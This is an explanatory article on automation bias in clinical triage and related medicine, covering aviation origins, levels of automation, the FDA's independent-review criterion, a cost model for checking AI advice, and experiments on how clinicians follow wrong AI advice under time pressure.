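# Automation bias in clinical triage and the FDA's test for independent review of AI outputs

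## What are automation bias, triage and independent review?

Automation bias is people's tendency to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems. It occurs in hospital triage, the sorting of patients so that the most urgent get care first, because software now proposes urgency ratings that a nurse may have only a minute or two to accept or change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, considers this bias when it decides which software counts as a medical device.

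Suppose a 58-year-old woman arrives at a crowded emergency department one evening and tells the triage nurse that she feels "just off", tired and a little sick, but nothing specific. The nurse enters her age, complaint and vital signs, and the software suggests level 4 on a scale from 1 (immediate danger) to 5 (can safely wait). The woman is having a heart attack. Her skin is clammy and her jaw aches, which the nurse could learn by touching her wrist and asking one more question. But eleven people are queueing behind her and level 4 looks reasonable, so the nurse accepts it and the woman sits down to wait.

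The case is invented, but its details reflect published accounts. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, gives a woman who feels "just off" as an example of the patients such systems fail, even when they are good at spotting someone at risk of a heart attack. Nurses already use these tools, often to their patients' benefit. Cheng (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses with an AI triage tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. So the tool that misjudged the woman in this case may well be a good one overall.

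The nurse has made a commission error, which means following automated advice that is wrong. An omission error means failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Suppose the same department has software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An old man arrives confused but with a normal temperature, and no alarm sounds. A nurse moves on to the next patient, though they would have suspected sepsis before the department had the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on programs that advise health professionals, uses the same two categories.

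### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots used the computers that had begun to detect faults and recommend actions in airliners. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues used the term for omission and commission errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On this definition, the fault is that the person relies on a heuristic, or mental shortcut, and stops looking for other evidence and thinking about it.

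In one simulator test, pilots took the shortcut despite believing that a fire message alone was not enough to diagnose an engine fire. Before flying, they heard a reminder that five other indicators were available. A false fire message then appeared on the cockpit display. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), almost all of them shut down an engine, though they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was insufficient.

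*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a laboratory experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flight task while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

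Yet the aided students did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. On the 88 events where the aid was right, they responded correctly to 83 and the unaided students to 72. On the twelve where it failed, they got fewer than six right, while the unaided students got nearly all twelve. The participants were undergraduates doing a button-pressing task for course credit, so the sizes of these differences are weak evidence about nurses. The more important finding is that an aid can raise the total score and still cause errors that the same person would not have made alone.

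Medical researchers later found a similar pattern. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent, and incorrect or missing alerts raised them by 86.6 per cent. As an example from clinical practice, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, cite a study of electrocardiograms (heart tracings) that a machine had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and clotting.

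It is less clear whether the bias depends on the advice coming from a machine. Skitka concluded that the bias is unique to automated settings, but compared having an automated aid only with having no aid. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. Some of what is called automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice too readily when uncertain.

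### Complacency, anchoring and justified reliance

Automation complacency is a related problem in which a person stops watching a system because it usually works. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on the risks of machine learning in medicine, says people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, they are juggling several tasks, and their shift is nearly over. These conditions are common at many triage desks. Complacency readily produces omission errors, and in Skitka's experiment the students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more of both omission and commission errors. But a nurse can study a rating closely and still give it too much weight, which is automation bias without complacency.

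Anchoring means staying too close to a first value, whatever its source. If the software suggests level 4, the patient's signs call for level 2, and the nurse settles on 3, the suggestion has influenced the nurse's judgement even though the nurse did not accept it. A colleague's guess or the nurse's own first impression could have the same effect. Anchoring and automation bias overlap in practice. Sánchez describes "uncalibrated reliance", in which the clinician anchors on the software's output and defers to it when they disagree. In calibrated reliance, the clinician forms a view first, treats the output as one piece of evidence, and checks when the two conflict.

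A nurse who follows a tool shows automation bias when contrary evidence was available and, because of the tool's rating, the nurse didn't look for it or didn't use it. Following a good tool is not in itself bias, since no nurse can recheck everything and a tool that is right more often than the nurse deserves weight. A bad outcome doesn't prove over-reliance. If the woman in the waiting room had shown no sign of a heart problem, accepting level 4 would have been a reasonable decision that turned out badly. People can also make the opposite error and ignore a tool that would have helped them. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring software, uses the standard terms "misuse" for over-reliance and "disuse" for under-reliance.

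### Triage and its two errors

The word triage comes from the French for sorting, and histories of it usually begin with Dominique-Jean Larrey, a surgeon in the French revolutionary army. According to Basu, armies then left the wounded where they fell until the fighting stopped, a wait that Larrey measured at 24 to 36 hours. Larrey's light horse-drawn ambulances cut it to about an hour. Most modern emergency departments sort patients into five levels, based on a short interview and a few measurements.

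Under-triage ranks an urgent case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage ranks a case as more urgent than it is. An under-triaged patient may deteriorate or die in a waiting room where nobody is watching closely. Over-triage takes up a bed and staff time and may lead to unneeded tests. This is usually the smaller harm for any one patient, but in a full department every false emergency delays someone else, who may be having a heart attack.

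Two figures describe how a tool performs on this task. Sensitivity is the share of urgent cases that it marks as urgent. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it leaves unmarked. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 50 are urgent. A tool that marks 45 of the 50 has a sensitivity of 90 per cent. If it also leaves 760 of the other 950 unmarked, its specificity is 80 per cent. It has under-triaged 5 patients and over-triaged 190. Although both percentages are fairly high, only 45 of the 235 patients it marked, about one in five, are urgent, because so few of the arriving patients are urgent.

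A tool's accuracy can hide automation bias. In the same example, suppose a nurse working alone would find 40 of the 50 urgent patients, but finds 45 by following the tool every time. If the nurse's misses are unrelated to the tool's, the nurse alone would have caught four of the five patients the tool missed. A nurse who accepted every correct alarm and also looked for patients the tool had missed would find 49. The nurse who over-relies on the tool therefore misses four urgent patients who could have been found, but a before-and-after comparison would show only the gain of five.

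Tools in use can be far weaker than this one. Sánchez reports an external evaluation of a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals had installed before anyone tested it independently. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases (sensitivity 33 per cent, specificity 83 per cent), and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not recognised how badly it performed. They see alerts one patient at a time, which does not show them how often the model misses cases.

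A hospital can usually lower the threshold at which a tool raises an alarm. This increases sensitivity but reduces specificity, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one patient. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) roughly modelled this trade-off in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*. In their model, AI-assisted triage produced 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits, and 45 to 120 more false escalations. That is three or four false alarms for each additional patient caught, if the low ends of the two ranges correspond and the high ends do too. Many clinicians would accept that rate, but the figures are projections from assumed thresholds, and nobody has yet observed them in a working department.

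### Levels of automation

A nurse's opportunity to catch an error depends partly on how much of the decision the software makes. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a human used to do. The degree of independence varies, and in 2000 the engineering psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out a widely used ten-level scale for it, building on earlier work by Sheridan. The scale is condensed below, with triage examples added.

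| Level | What the software does | At the triage desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The nurse rates the patient unaided |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, narrows them down, or suggests one | The screen shows "level 4" as a suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a human approves | The rating enters the queue when the nurse clicks "accept" |
| 6 | Acts unless a human vetoes it in a limited time | The rating takes effect after 30 seconds unless the nurse changes it |
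| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the human always, on request, or only when its own rules call for it | The queue reorders itself and the nurse may get a notice |
| 10 | Acts alone and leaves the human out | The queue runs with no nurse involved |

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software can rank high on the scale at one stage and low at another. A bedside monitor may collect every reading by itself and leave all the judgement to the nurse.

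Up to level 5, there is a human in the loop, meaning that the human and the machine decide together. From level 6 to level 9, the human is at best on the loop, meaning that the machine decides and a human checks the result. Automation bias makes this distinction less clear. Software that only suggests a rating is nominally at level 4, but if the nurse clicks to accept every suggestion without looking, the department is in effect operating at level 7.

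### Decision support and the FDA

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. Much of it is simple, such as warnings that two drugs interact, reminders that a vaccination is due, and standard sets of orders for pneumonia. The FDA reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, and software can be a device. But in December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which, according to the FDA, removed some decision support from the legal definition of a device.

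Software that falls outside the definition is non-device decision support, and it must meet four conditions in the statute. Criterion 4, the one that bears on automation bias, requires the maker to intend the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Independent review means that the clinician examines this basis, so that the decision rests on the clinician's own judgement. For the woman with the heart attack, the nurse would have needed to know that the rating used her age, complaint and vital signs but nothing about her skin or jaw, and would have needed time to act on that knowledge. When the FDA judges whether such review is possible, it considers the level of automation and whether the decision is time-critical, meaning it must be made so soon that there is little time to check the advice. The agency gives examples of time-critical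 decisions but sets no limit in minutes or hours.

The FDA explains its current reading of the statute in guidance, which is not binding, and the word "should" in it marks a recommendation. A company may satisfy Criterion 4 in some other way. But the statute is binding, so a company that departs from the guidance risks the FDA regarding its product as an unauthorised device.

### Two kinds of adverse-event triage

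An adverse event is an unwanted medical occurrence after the use of a drug or device, whether or not the product caused it. Adverse-event triage means deciding which suspected events need attention first, and it happens both at the bedside and in drug-safety offices at companies and regulators. At the bedside, a nurse who sees a patient's lips begin to swell ten minutes after the first dose of an antibiotic has to judge at once whether this is the start of a dangerous allergic reaction. A drug-safety office may receive the same event days later as an individual case safety report, a standard-format account of an adverse event in one patient. Staff there sort incoming reports by how serious and how unexpected the events are, to meet legal deadlines measured in days. If software ranks the swelling too low at the bedside, the patient may stop breathing. Ranking the report too low in the office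 puts people who have yet to take the drug at risk, since the original patient's treatment is long over.

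## Why might time pressure make clinicians rely more on automated advice?

Checking advice takes time and attention, and a hurried clinician is short of both. Most explanations of why time pressure should increase reliance on software start from this fact but differ on what goes wrong. The clinician may be attending to something else, or may find the check too much work. A long run of good advice may have weakened the habit of checking. The clinician may also have to decide before the contrary evidence arrives.

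### Divided attention and the work of checking

A triage nurse has to monitor the software while talking to a patient, watching the queue and answering a colleague's question. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of people working with automated systems and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not overcome it. Time pressure fits this account because it leaves less time for the same tasks.

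But divided attention can't be the whole explanation. Lyell and Coiera (2017) screened 890 papers for *Automation bias and verification complexity* and kept 40, six of them from health care, in which people could have checked the automation and done the task by hand. They found automation bias even in people doing a single task, typically when diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and when the advice was hard to verify. Most researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had believed that it occurs only when people juggle several tasks. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, too, interruptions made no difference to the number of automation bias errors, which surprised the researchers.

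Lyell and Coiera use the term "verification complexity" for how hard it is to check whether advice is right. A nurse can check a warning about an excessive dose by looking up one number, but checking a triage rating means weighing the patient's age, complaint and vital signs together, and considering any relevant information the software didn't receive. Lyell and Coiera suggest that the mental load of the decision matters more than the number of tasks. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

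In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed the logs of 120 medical students who prescribed drugs in a simulated system with a built-in drug reference. When students used the reference at all, they spent 34 per cent of their time reading it if they had no alerts, 27 per cent if the alerts were wrong and 18 per cent if the alerts were right. The students had no deadline, so people evidently cut back on checking even when they have time for it. A deadline would presumably make them check even less, although this experiment could not show that.

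Among the same students, those who missed errors had experienced a lower mental load than those who caught them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that overload causes the bias. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera favour the view that people are "cognitive misers", who prefer quick and adequate thinking to slow and accurate thinking. If so, time pressure matters mainly because it makes people even less willing to spend time on a check they were already inclined to skip, and less because it overwhelms them.

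### Reliable tools and late evidence

A tool that is usually right gives its users little reason to check it. If one in twenty of its ratings is wrong, a nurse who checks every rating will find no error in nineteen out of twenty. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a feedback loop in which each unchecked output that turns out well makes the next check seem less necessary. Time pressure speeds up this loop. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues summarise earlier research on how people cope with too little time: they work faster, filter out the information that seems least important, and leave some out altogether. A nurse who is short of time may well skip a check that has found no error for weeks.

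The kind of advice may also matter. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people reportedly stop looking for further evidence most readily when a machine classifies a case as normal. At a triage desk, patients classified this way are sent to the waiting room.

Under time pressure, even an attentive and sceptical nurse may rely on the software's suggestion because it appears as soon as the vital signs are entered, while evidence against it tends to come later. That evidence may be a second blood pressure reading, a heart tracing that takes ten minutes, or a daughter who arrives and says that her father is never confused like this. A nurse who has to decide within a minute must do so without it. Diligence does little to prevent the resulting error, so it would be unfair to call it a lapse.

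Psychologists add that haste changes how people think about the evidence they have. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) draws on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion which holds that people process information thoroughly when they have time and motivation, and rely on shortcuts when they are hurried or the information is limited or ambiguous. Following a software recommendation is a convenient shortcut. But Kupfer and colleagues studied hiring decisions and varied the participants' instructions and the display, so they assumed the effect of time and did not test it.

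Experiments have produced mixed evidence for the theory that time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one earlier experiment in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. In the paper's own experiment, pathology experts gave an AI's estimates more weight when hurried, but they did not switch from a correct answer to a wrong one more often.

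### When is a check worth the delay?

Some of this reliance may be sensible, and a simple model helps separate that part from the bias. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error in the time available, L the harm avoided by finding it, and c the harm caused by the delay, in the same units as L. At a triage desk, c includes the harm to everyone waiting behind the patient.

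A nurse who accepts the advice unchecked faces an expected harm of p × L. A nurse who checks still misses a share 1 − d of the errors and also pays for the delay, so the expected harm is p × (1 − d) × L + c. Checking is the better choice when the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

p × d × L > c

Suppose that the advice is wrong 5 per cent of the time (p = 0.05) and that catching an error avoids 100 units of harm (L = 100). On a quiet morning, a check finds 80 per cent of errors, but the delay it creates causes 2 units of harm. During the evening rush, the nurse only has time to glance at the notes, which finds 30 per cent of errors, and the longer queue raises the harm from delay to 5 units. These numbers are illustrative.

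| Situation | d | c | p × d × L | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet morning | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | Check |
| Less time, same cost of delay | 0.3 | 2 | 1.5 | Accept |
| Same time, higher cost of delay | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | Accept |
| Evening rush | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | Accept |

With these figures, either change alone makes accepting the software's advice more worthwhile than checking it. In the evening rush, checking every patient would be worthwhile only if the software were wrong at least about one time in six.

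Out of 1,000 patients, the software misjudges 50. Nurses who check every patient on quiet mornings catch 40 of those errors. Nurses who accept every rating in the evening rush catch none. They are still right to accept, because hurried checks would catch only 15 errors, preventing 1,500 units of harm but causing 5,000. Each acceptance is reasonable, but the evening nurses' approvals make the ratings no more accurate than the software alone.

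Even a hurried nurse should sometimes check. Touching a patient's wrist and asking one more question might take ten seconds. If that finds 30 per cent of errors and its burden is only half a unit, its expected benefit is three times its burden, even during the rush. The chance of error also varies between patients. If the software is wrong about one in five of those with vague complaints, then p × d × L is 6 for them, and even the more burdensome evening check is worthwhile. In these terms, a nurse shows automation bias when the rating on the screen makes an error seem unlikely and the nurse therefore skips a check that was worth making.

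Nurses rarely know these quantities, and their confidence may mislead them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and less burdened, even when they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

The value of d depends heavily on where the contrary evidence is. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, studied a tool that advises whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19, based only on how severe the COVID-19 is. In one of their invented cases, the patient needed admission for a complication of chemotherapy he had received three days earlier, so a clinician had to look beyond the score to see this. The tool could also display the factors behind each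 score, but some participants found that this made it more effort to use, so an explanation meant to raise d can also raise c.

The model leaves out the risk that a clinician making a hurried check will replace good advice with a worse judgement. Including this risk would strengthen the case for accepting the advice.

### Cummings (2004) and the evidence from missile planning

The FDA's source on automation bias is *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) by Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot. Cummings argues that once people accept a computer's solution as correct, they tend to disregard contradictory information or not look for it, and that time-critical settings can make this worse. She therefore advises against high levels of automation where time is short, conditions keep changing and the aid is imperfect.

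Cummings drew on evidence from aviation and military command and did not test time pressure in clinicians. The remark about urgency is a general argument about how people behave in such settings. It plausibly applies to triage, where decisions are also quick and information is incomplete. But a nurse can question the patient and notice signs such as clammy skin, and so has more independent ways to discover that the computer is wrong than an operator who sees the world only through a screen.

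Boussemart and colleagues, who included Cummings, later varied the time available. Their 16 participants, mostly students, had five minutes to match missiles to missions, by hand or with an automated planner. In one of two scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving participants 90 seconds to start again. The odds of using the planner were twice as high in that scenario. This is evidence that hurried people use automation more, but it doesn't show that they rely on it too much. The planner's solutions always met the basic requirements, though they were rarely the best available, so using it may well have been wise. The participant who scored highest in the hurried scenario trusted the planner, accepted its plan and then improved it by changing two missiles.

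### Why hurried people might ignore the advice

Other participants in the same experiment did the opposite. Several said afterwards that they should have used the planner when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Some had refused to use it at all, and most of them felt that learning it wasn't worth the effort. Advice takes time to read and understand, and a person with 90 seconds left may not want to spend that time. A nurse could likewise ignore a risk score that takes two clicks to open.

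False alarms give people another reason to ignore advice. *Deciding with the machine*, a paper on nursing judgement, describes a ward nurse who receives a third sepsis alert in one night for patients who seem stable on examination. After weeks of false alarms, the nurse dismisses it by reflex. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains how a harder task can either increase or decrease people's reliance on an aid. They may rely on it more because they doubt themselves, even when they would do better alone. But the aid also makes more mistakes on hard tasks, and users who notice those mistakes trust it less.

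The model also applies to alerts if p is the chance that dismissing one would be a mistake. About 88 per cent of the alerts from the widely installed sepsis model that Sánchez describes were false, so p is about 0.12. With the quiet-morning figures, checking an alert is worth 0.12 × 0.8 × 100, or 9.6, against a cost of 2, so dismissing it by reflex is a serious mistake. In the evening rush, the value falls to 3.6 and the cost rises to 5, so dismissing alerts becomes the better choice, even though some of the patients do have sepsis.

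The two predictions are compatible if hurried people mostly take whichever action is quickest. It is quicker to accept a rating the software has already filled in than to check it, and quicker to close an alert than to stop work and do the examination it recommends. Time pressure would then reduce checking in both cases, and the screen's design would largely determine whether clinicians appeared to trust the software too much or too little. For example, the same nurse could close the third sepsis alert of the night unread and, an hour later, leave a deteriorating patient alone because no alert had appeared.

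## What do experiments show about wrong advice and time pressure?

Doctors at every level of experience follow wrong advice from software, even when they have time to think about it. Several experiments have shown this, mostly by planting errors in the advice. Fewer experiments have varied how much time people had, and their results conflict. In the experiment closest to clinical work, a ten-second countdown did not make experts abandon right answers more often, though it may have made their errors larger when they did.

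### Wrong advice without a tight deadline

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade. The radiologists thought a new AI system had produced it, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

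| Radiologists | Images graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Images graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 images with wrong suggestions, the least experienced radiologists got two or three right on average, and the most experienced got five or six. The least experienced were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggested grade that was too high, an error that resembles over-triage.

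These figures probably exaggerate what happens in a screening clinic. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The comparison also combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, because it compares images with right suggestions to images with wrong ones and includes no unaided reading. If an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have graded 60 per cent of the images correctly, right advice raised accuracy by about 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40.

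A smaller study that Sánchez describes did include unaided reading, and it tested omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent when they read alone and 39 per cent with the AI. Eye tracking showed that the readers' eyes settled less often and for less time on these cases, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. This suggests that they searched less, rather than that they saw the cancers and dismissed them. Here too, the researchers had chosen a set of cases with unusually many AI errors.

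Doctors working from written cases make similar mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the doctors and planted errors in three of the six cases for the other half. Doctors given unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and their leading diagnosis was correct 90.5 per cent of the time. Those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, and their leading diagnosis was correct 76.1 per cent of the time.

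Those averages cover all six cases, although the advice differed in only three. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the cases where they appeared, the gap in reasoning scores on those three was about 23 points, twice the overall gap. It may have been larger still for doctors who read the advice, since only about 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, which is a long time by triage standards. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped, only that it didn't prevent the harm.

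This trial had no group without AI either, so part of the gap may be due to the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their performance without advice. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. The prescribing experiment with correct, incorrect and missing alerts had found the same pattern years earlier. The education paper also reports that correct advice multiplied the probability of an accurate decision by ten. This figure is probably an odds ratio, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10 per cent or less.

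Older research gives smaller figures. A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt proposed measuring automation bias through "negative consultations", in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues put the rates in that review at 6 to 11 per cent. The studies of negative consultations that they list date from 1999 to 2006, so they involve much older software for tasks such as reading heart tracings. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes a wrong clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely.

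Doctors can be very likely to give in to wrong advice even when the rate of negative consultations is low. Suppose a doctor consults a tool 100 times. The tool is wrong 20 times, and in 14 of those cases the doctor had the right answer beforehand. If the doctor switches to the tool's answer in seven of the 14, only 7 per cent of consultations are negative, but the doctor gave in half the times it was possible. The results for the radiologists look much worse partly because they count only images with wrong suggestions.

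Doctors don't always accept what software tells them, either. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. Their median scores were 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92 per cent. Whatever the reason, these physicians gained little from advice that was usually better than their own answers. Together with the trial in Pakistan, this suggests that doctors have trouble telling good advice from bad, which is a different problem from trusting machines too much in general.

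*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers also looked for signs of over-reliance and found none. They tested whether a classifier could distinguish clinical notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. The classifier did barely better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment. So the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments in full. But comparing whole sets of notes would miss an occasional wrong suggestion that changed one decision, and the researchers did not deliberately introduce errors to test for this.

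### Three claims about time pressure

People who say that time pressure worsens automation bias may mean different things. Suppose a triage tool gives wrong ratings to 100 patients, and an unhurried nurse follows ten of those ratings, each one level too low. Under time pressure, the nurse might follow 20, making the bias more frequent, or still follow ten but end up two levels too low each time, making each instance worse. Or the nurse might make more mistakes of every kind, including ones the tool never suggested. That would be a general decline in performance rather than automation bias, and a good tool might even reduce it.

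The experiments support the claim that performance generally declines under time pressure better than the claim that automation bias becomes more frequent. Writers often state the second claim as settled. For example, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) says recent reviews confirm that automation bias is more prevalent when decisions are time-pressured.

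*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment. The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in images of tissue were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

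The estimate matters because some genetic tests work only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. The test that the researchers had in mind requires a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so they counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure. A pathologist who estimates 40 per cent when the true figure is 15 may send the sample for a test that then misses a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

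### How often people follow wrong advice

In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts crossed the 25 per cent line to agree with it. They corrected an error in 29 of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Rosbach and colleagues count these 38 as automation bias, a rate of about 7 per cent. Nineteen occurred in the 280 estimates made with the countdown, and 19 in the 280 made without it.

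The AI's advice therefore did slightly more harm than good to decisions about testing, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. An estimate can become more accurate and still end up on the wrong side of the threshold for testing. If the true figure is 24 per cent, for example, moving from 5 to 26 per cent reduces the error but wrongly qualifies the sample for the test. The same can happen on a triage scale, where what matters is often whether a patient falls above or below the level that brings immediate care.

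The identical counts are only weak evidence that the countdown had no effect. With so few cases, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect runs from about four percentage points fewer errors to four points more. This rough calculation treats all the estimates as independent, but each expert supplied 20 of them, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The data make it unlikely that the countdown doubled the rate of automation bias, but they are compatible with a rise from 7 to 10 per cent, which would matter in a busy hospital.

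Experiments with laypeople have been larger. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) paid online participants to act as doctors to sick aliens. In each puzzle, participants had to work out the best medicine from an alien's symptoms and a set of rules. About 60 per cent of the AI's recommendations were the best medicine, 20 per cent were a second-best medicine that would also work, and 20 per cent were wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants accepted. To create time pressure, they showed one clock for the whole session and another that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle, a limit participants could overrun.

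In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Among those who saw the recommendation before answering, over-reliance was 51 per cent without the clocks and 56 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked with the clocks kept hurrying after they were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If clinicians behave the same way, a nurse who has rushed all evening may keep skipping checks for a while after the queue has cleared.

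To avoid this problem, Swaroop and colleagues gave each of 316 new participants a single 20-minute session, either with or without the clocks. This time, over-reliance rose significantly under time pressure among people who saw the recommendation first. In the same conditions, people who had to answer before seeing the recommendation relied less on bad advice, but they took longer and were no more accurate overall.

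This is the best evidence that hurried people follow bad advice more often. Apart from its use of aliens as patients, it has two weaknesses as evidence about clinicians. The participants had no expertise to rely on, whereas a pathologist or triage nurse has years of it. Also, about half of the bad recommendations were second-best medicines that would have worked. It may be sensible to settle for one of those when time is short and more patients are waiting, much as a nurse might accept a rating that is slightly off but safe.

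Experiments have found different effects of time pressure on how closely people follow an AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people had to study a problem before seeing the AI's suggestion from the time they had to decide afterwards. People were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to decide, but the effect of the time before the suggestion depended on the task. Rosbach and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people used an AI to predict students' performance, and those who were short of time stayed closer to its prediction.

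People can rely more on an aid without becoming more biased. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises research by Rice and Keller with a highly reliable aid. When people had enough time, they tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better. The same compliance with a poor aid would presumably have made them do worse.

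The effort it takes to disagree with advice may matter more than the time people have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. The experiment did not vary time, but its result fits the idea that hurried people take the quickest action.

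### How large the errors are

In the pathology experiment, experts who gave up a right answer made larger errors under time pressure. In the 38 cases where this happened, their final estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. If 20 per cent of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, overestimates of this size would put the figure at about 39 per cent without the countdown and 48 per cent with it. Either estimate would wrongly qualify the sample for the test, but a colleague reviewing the case would be more likely to notice the larger error.

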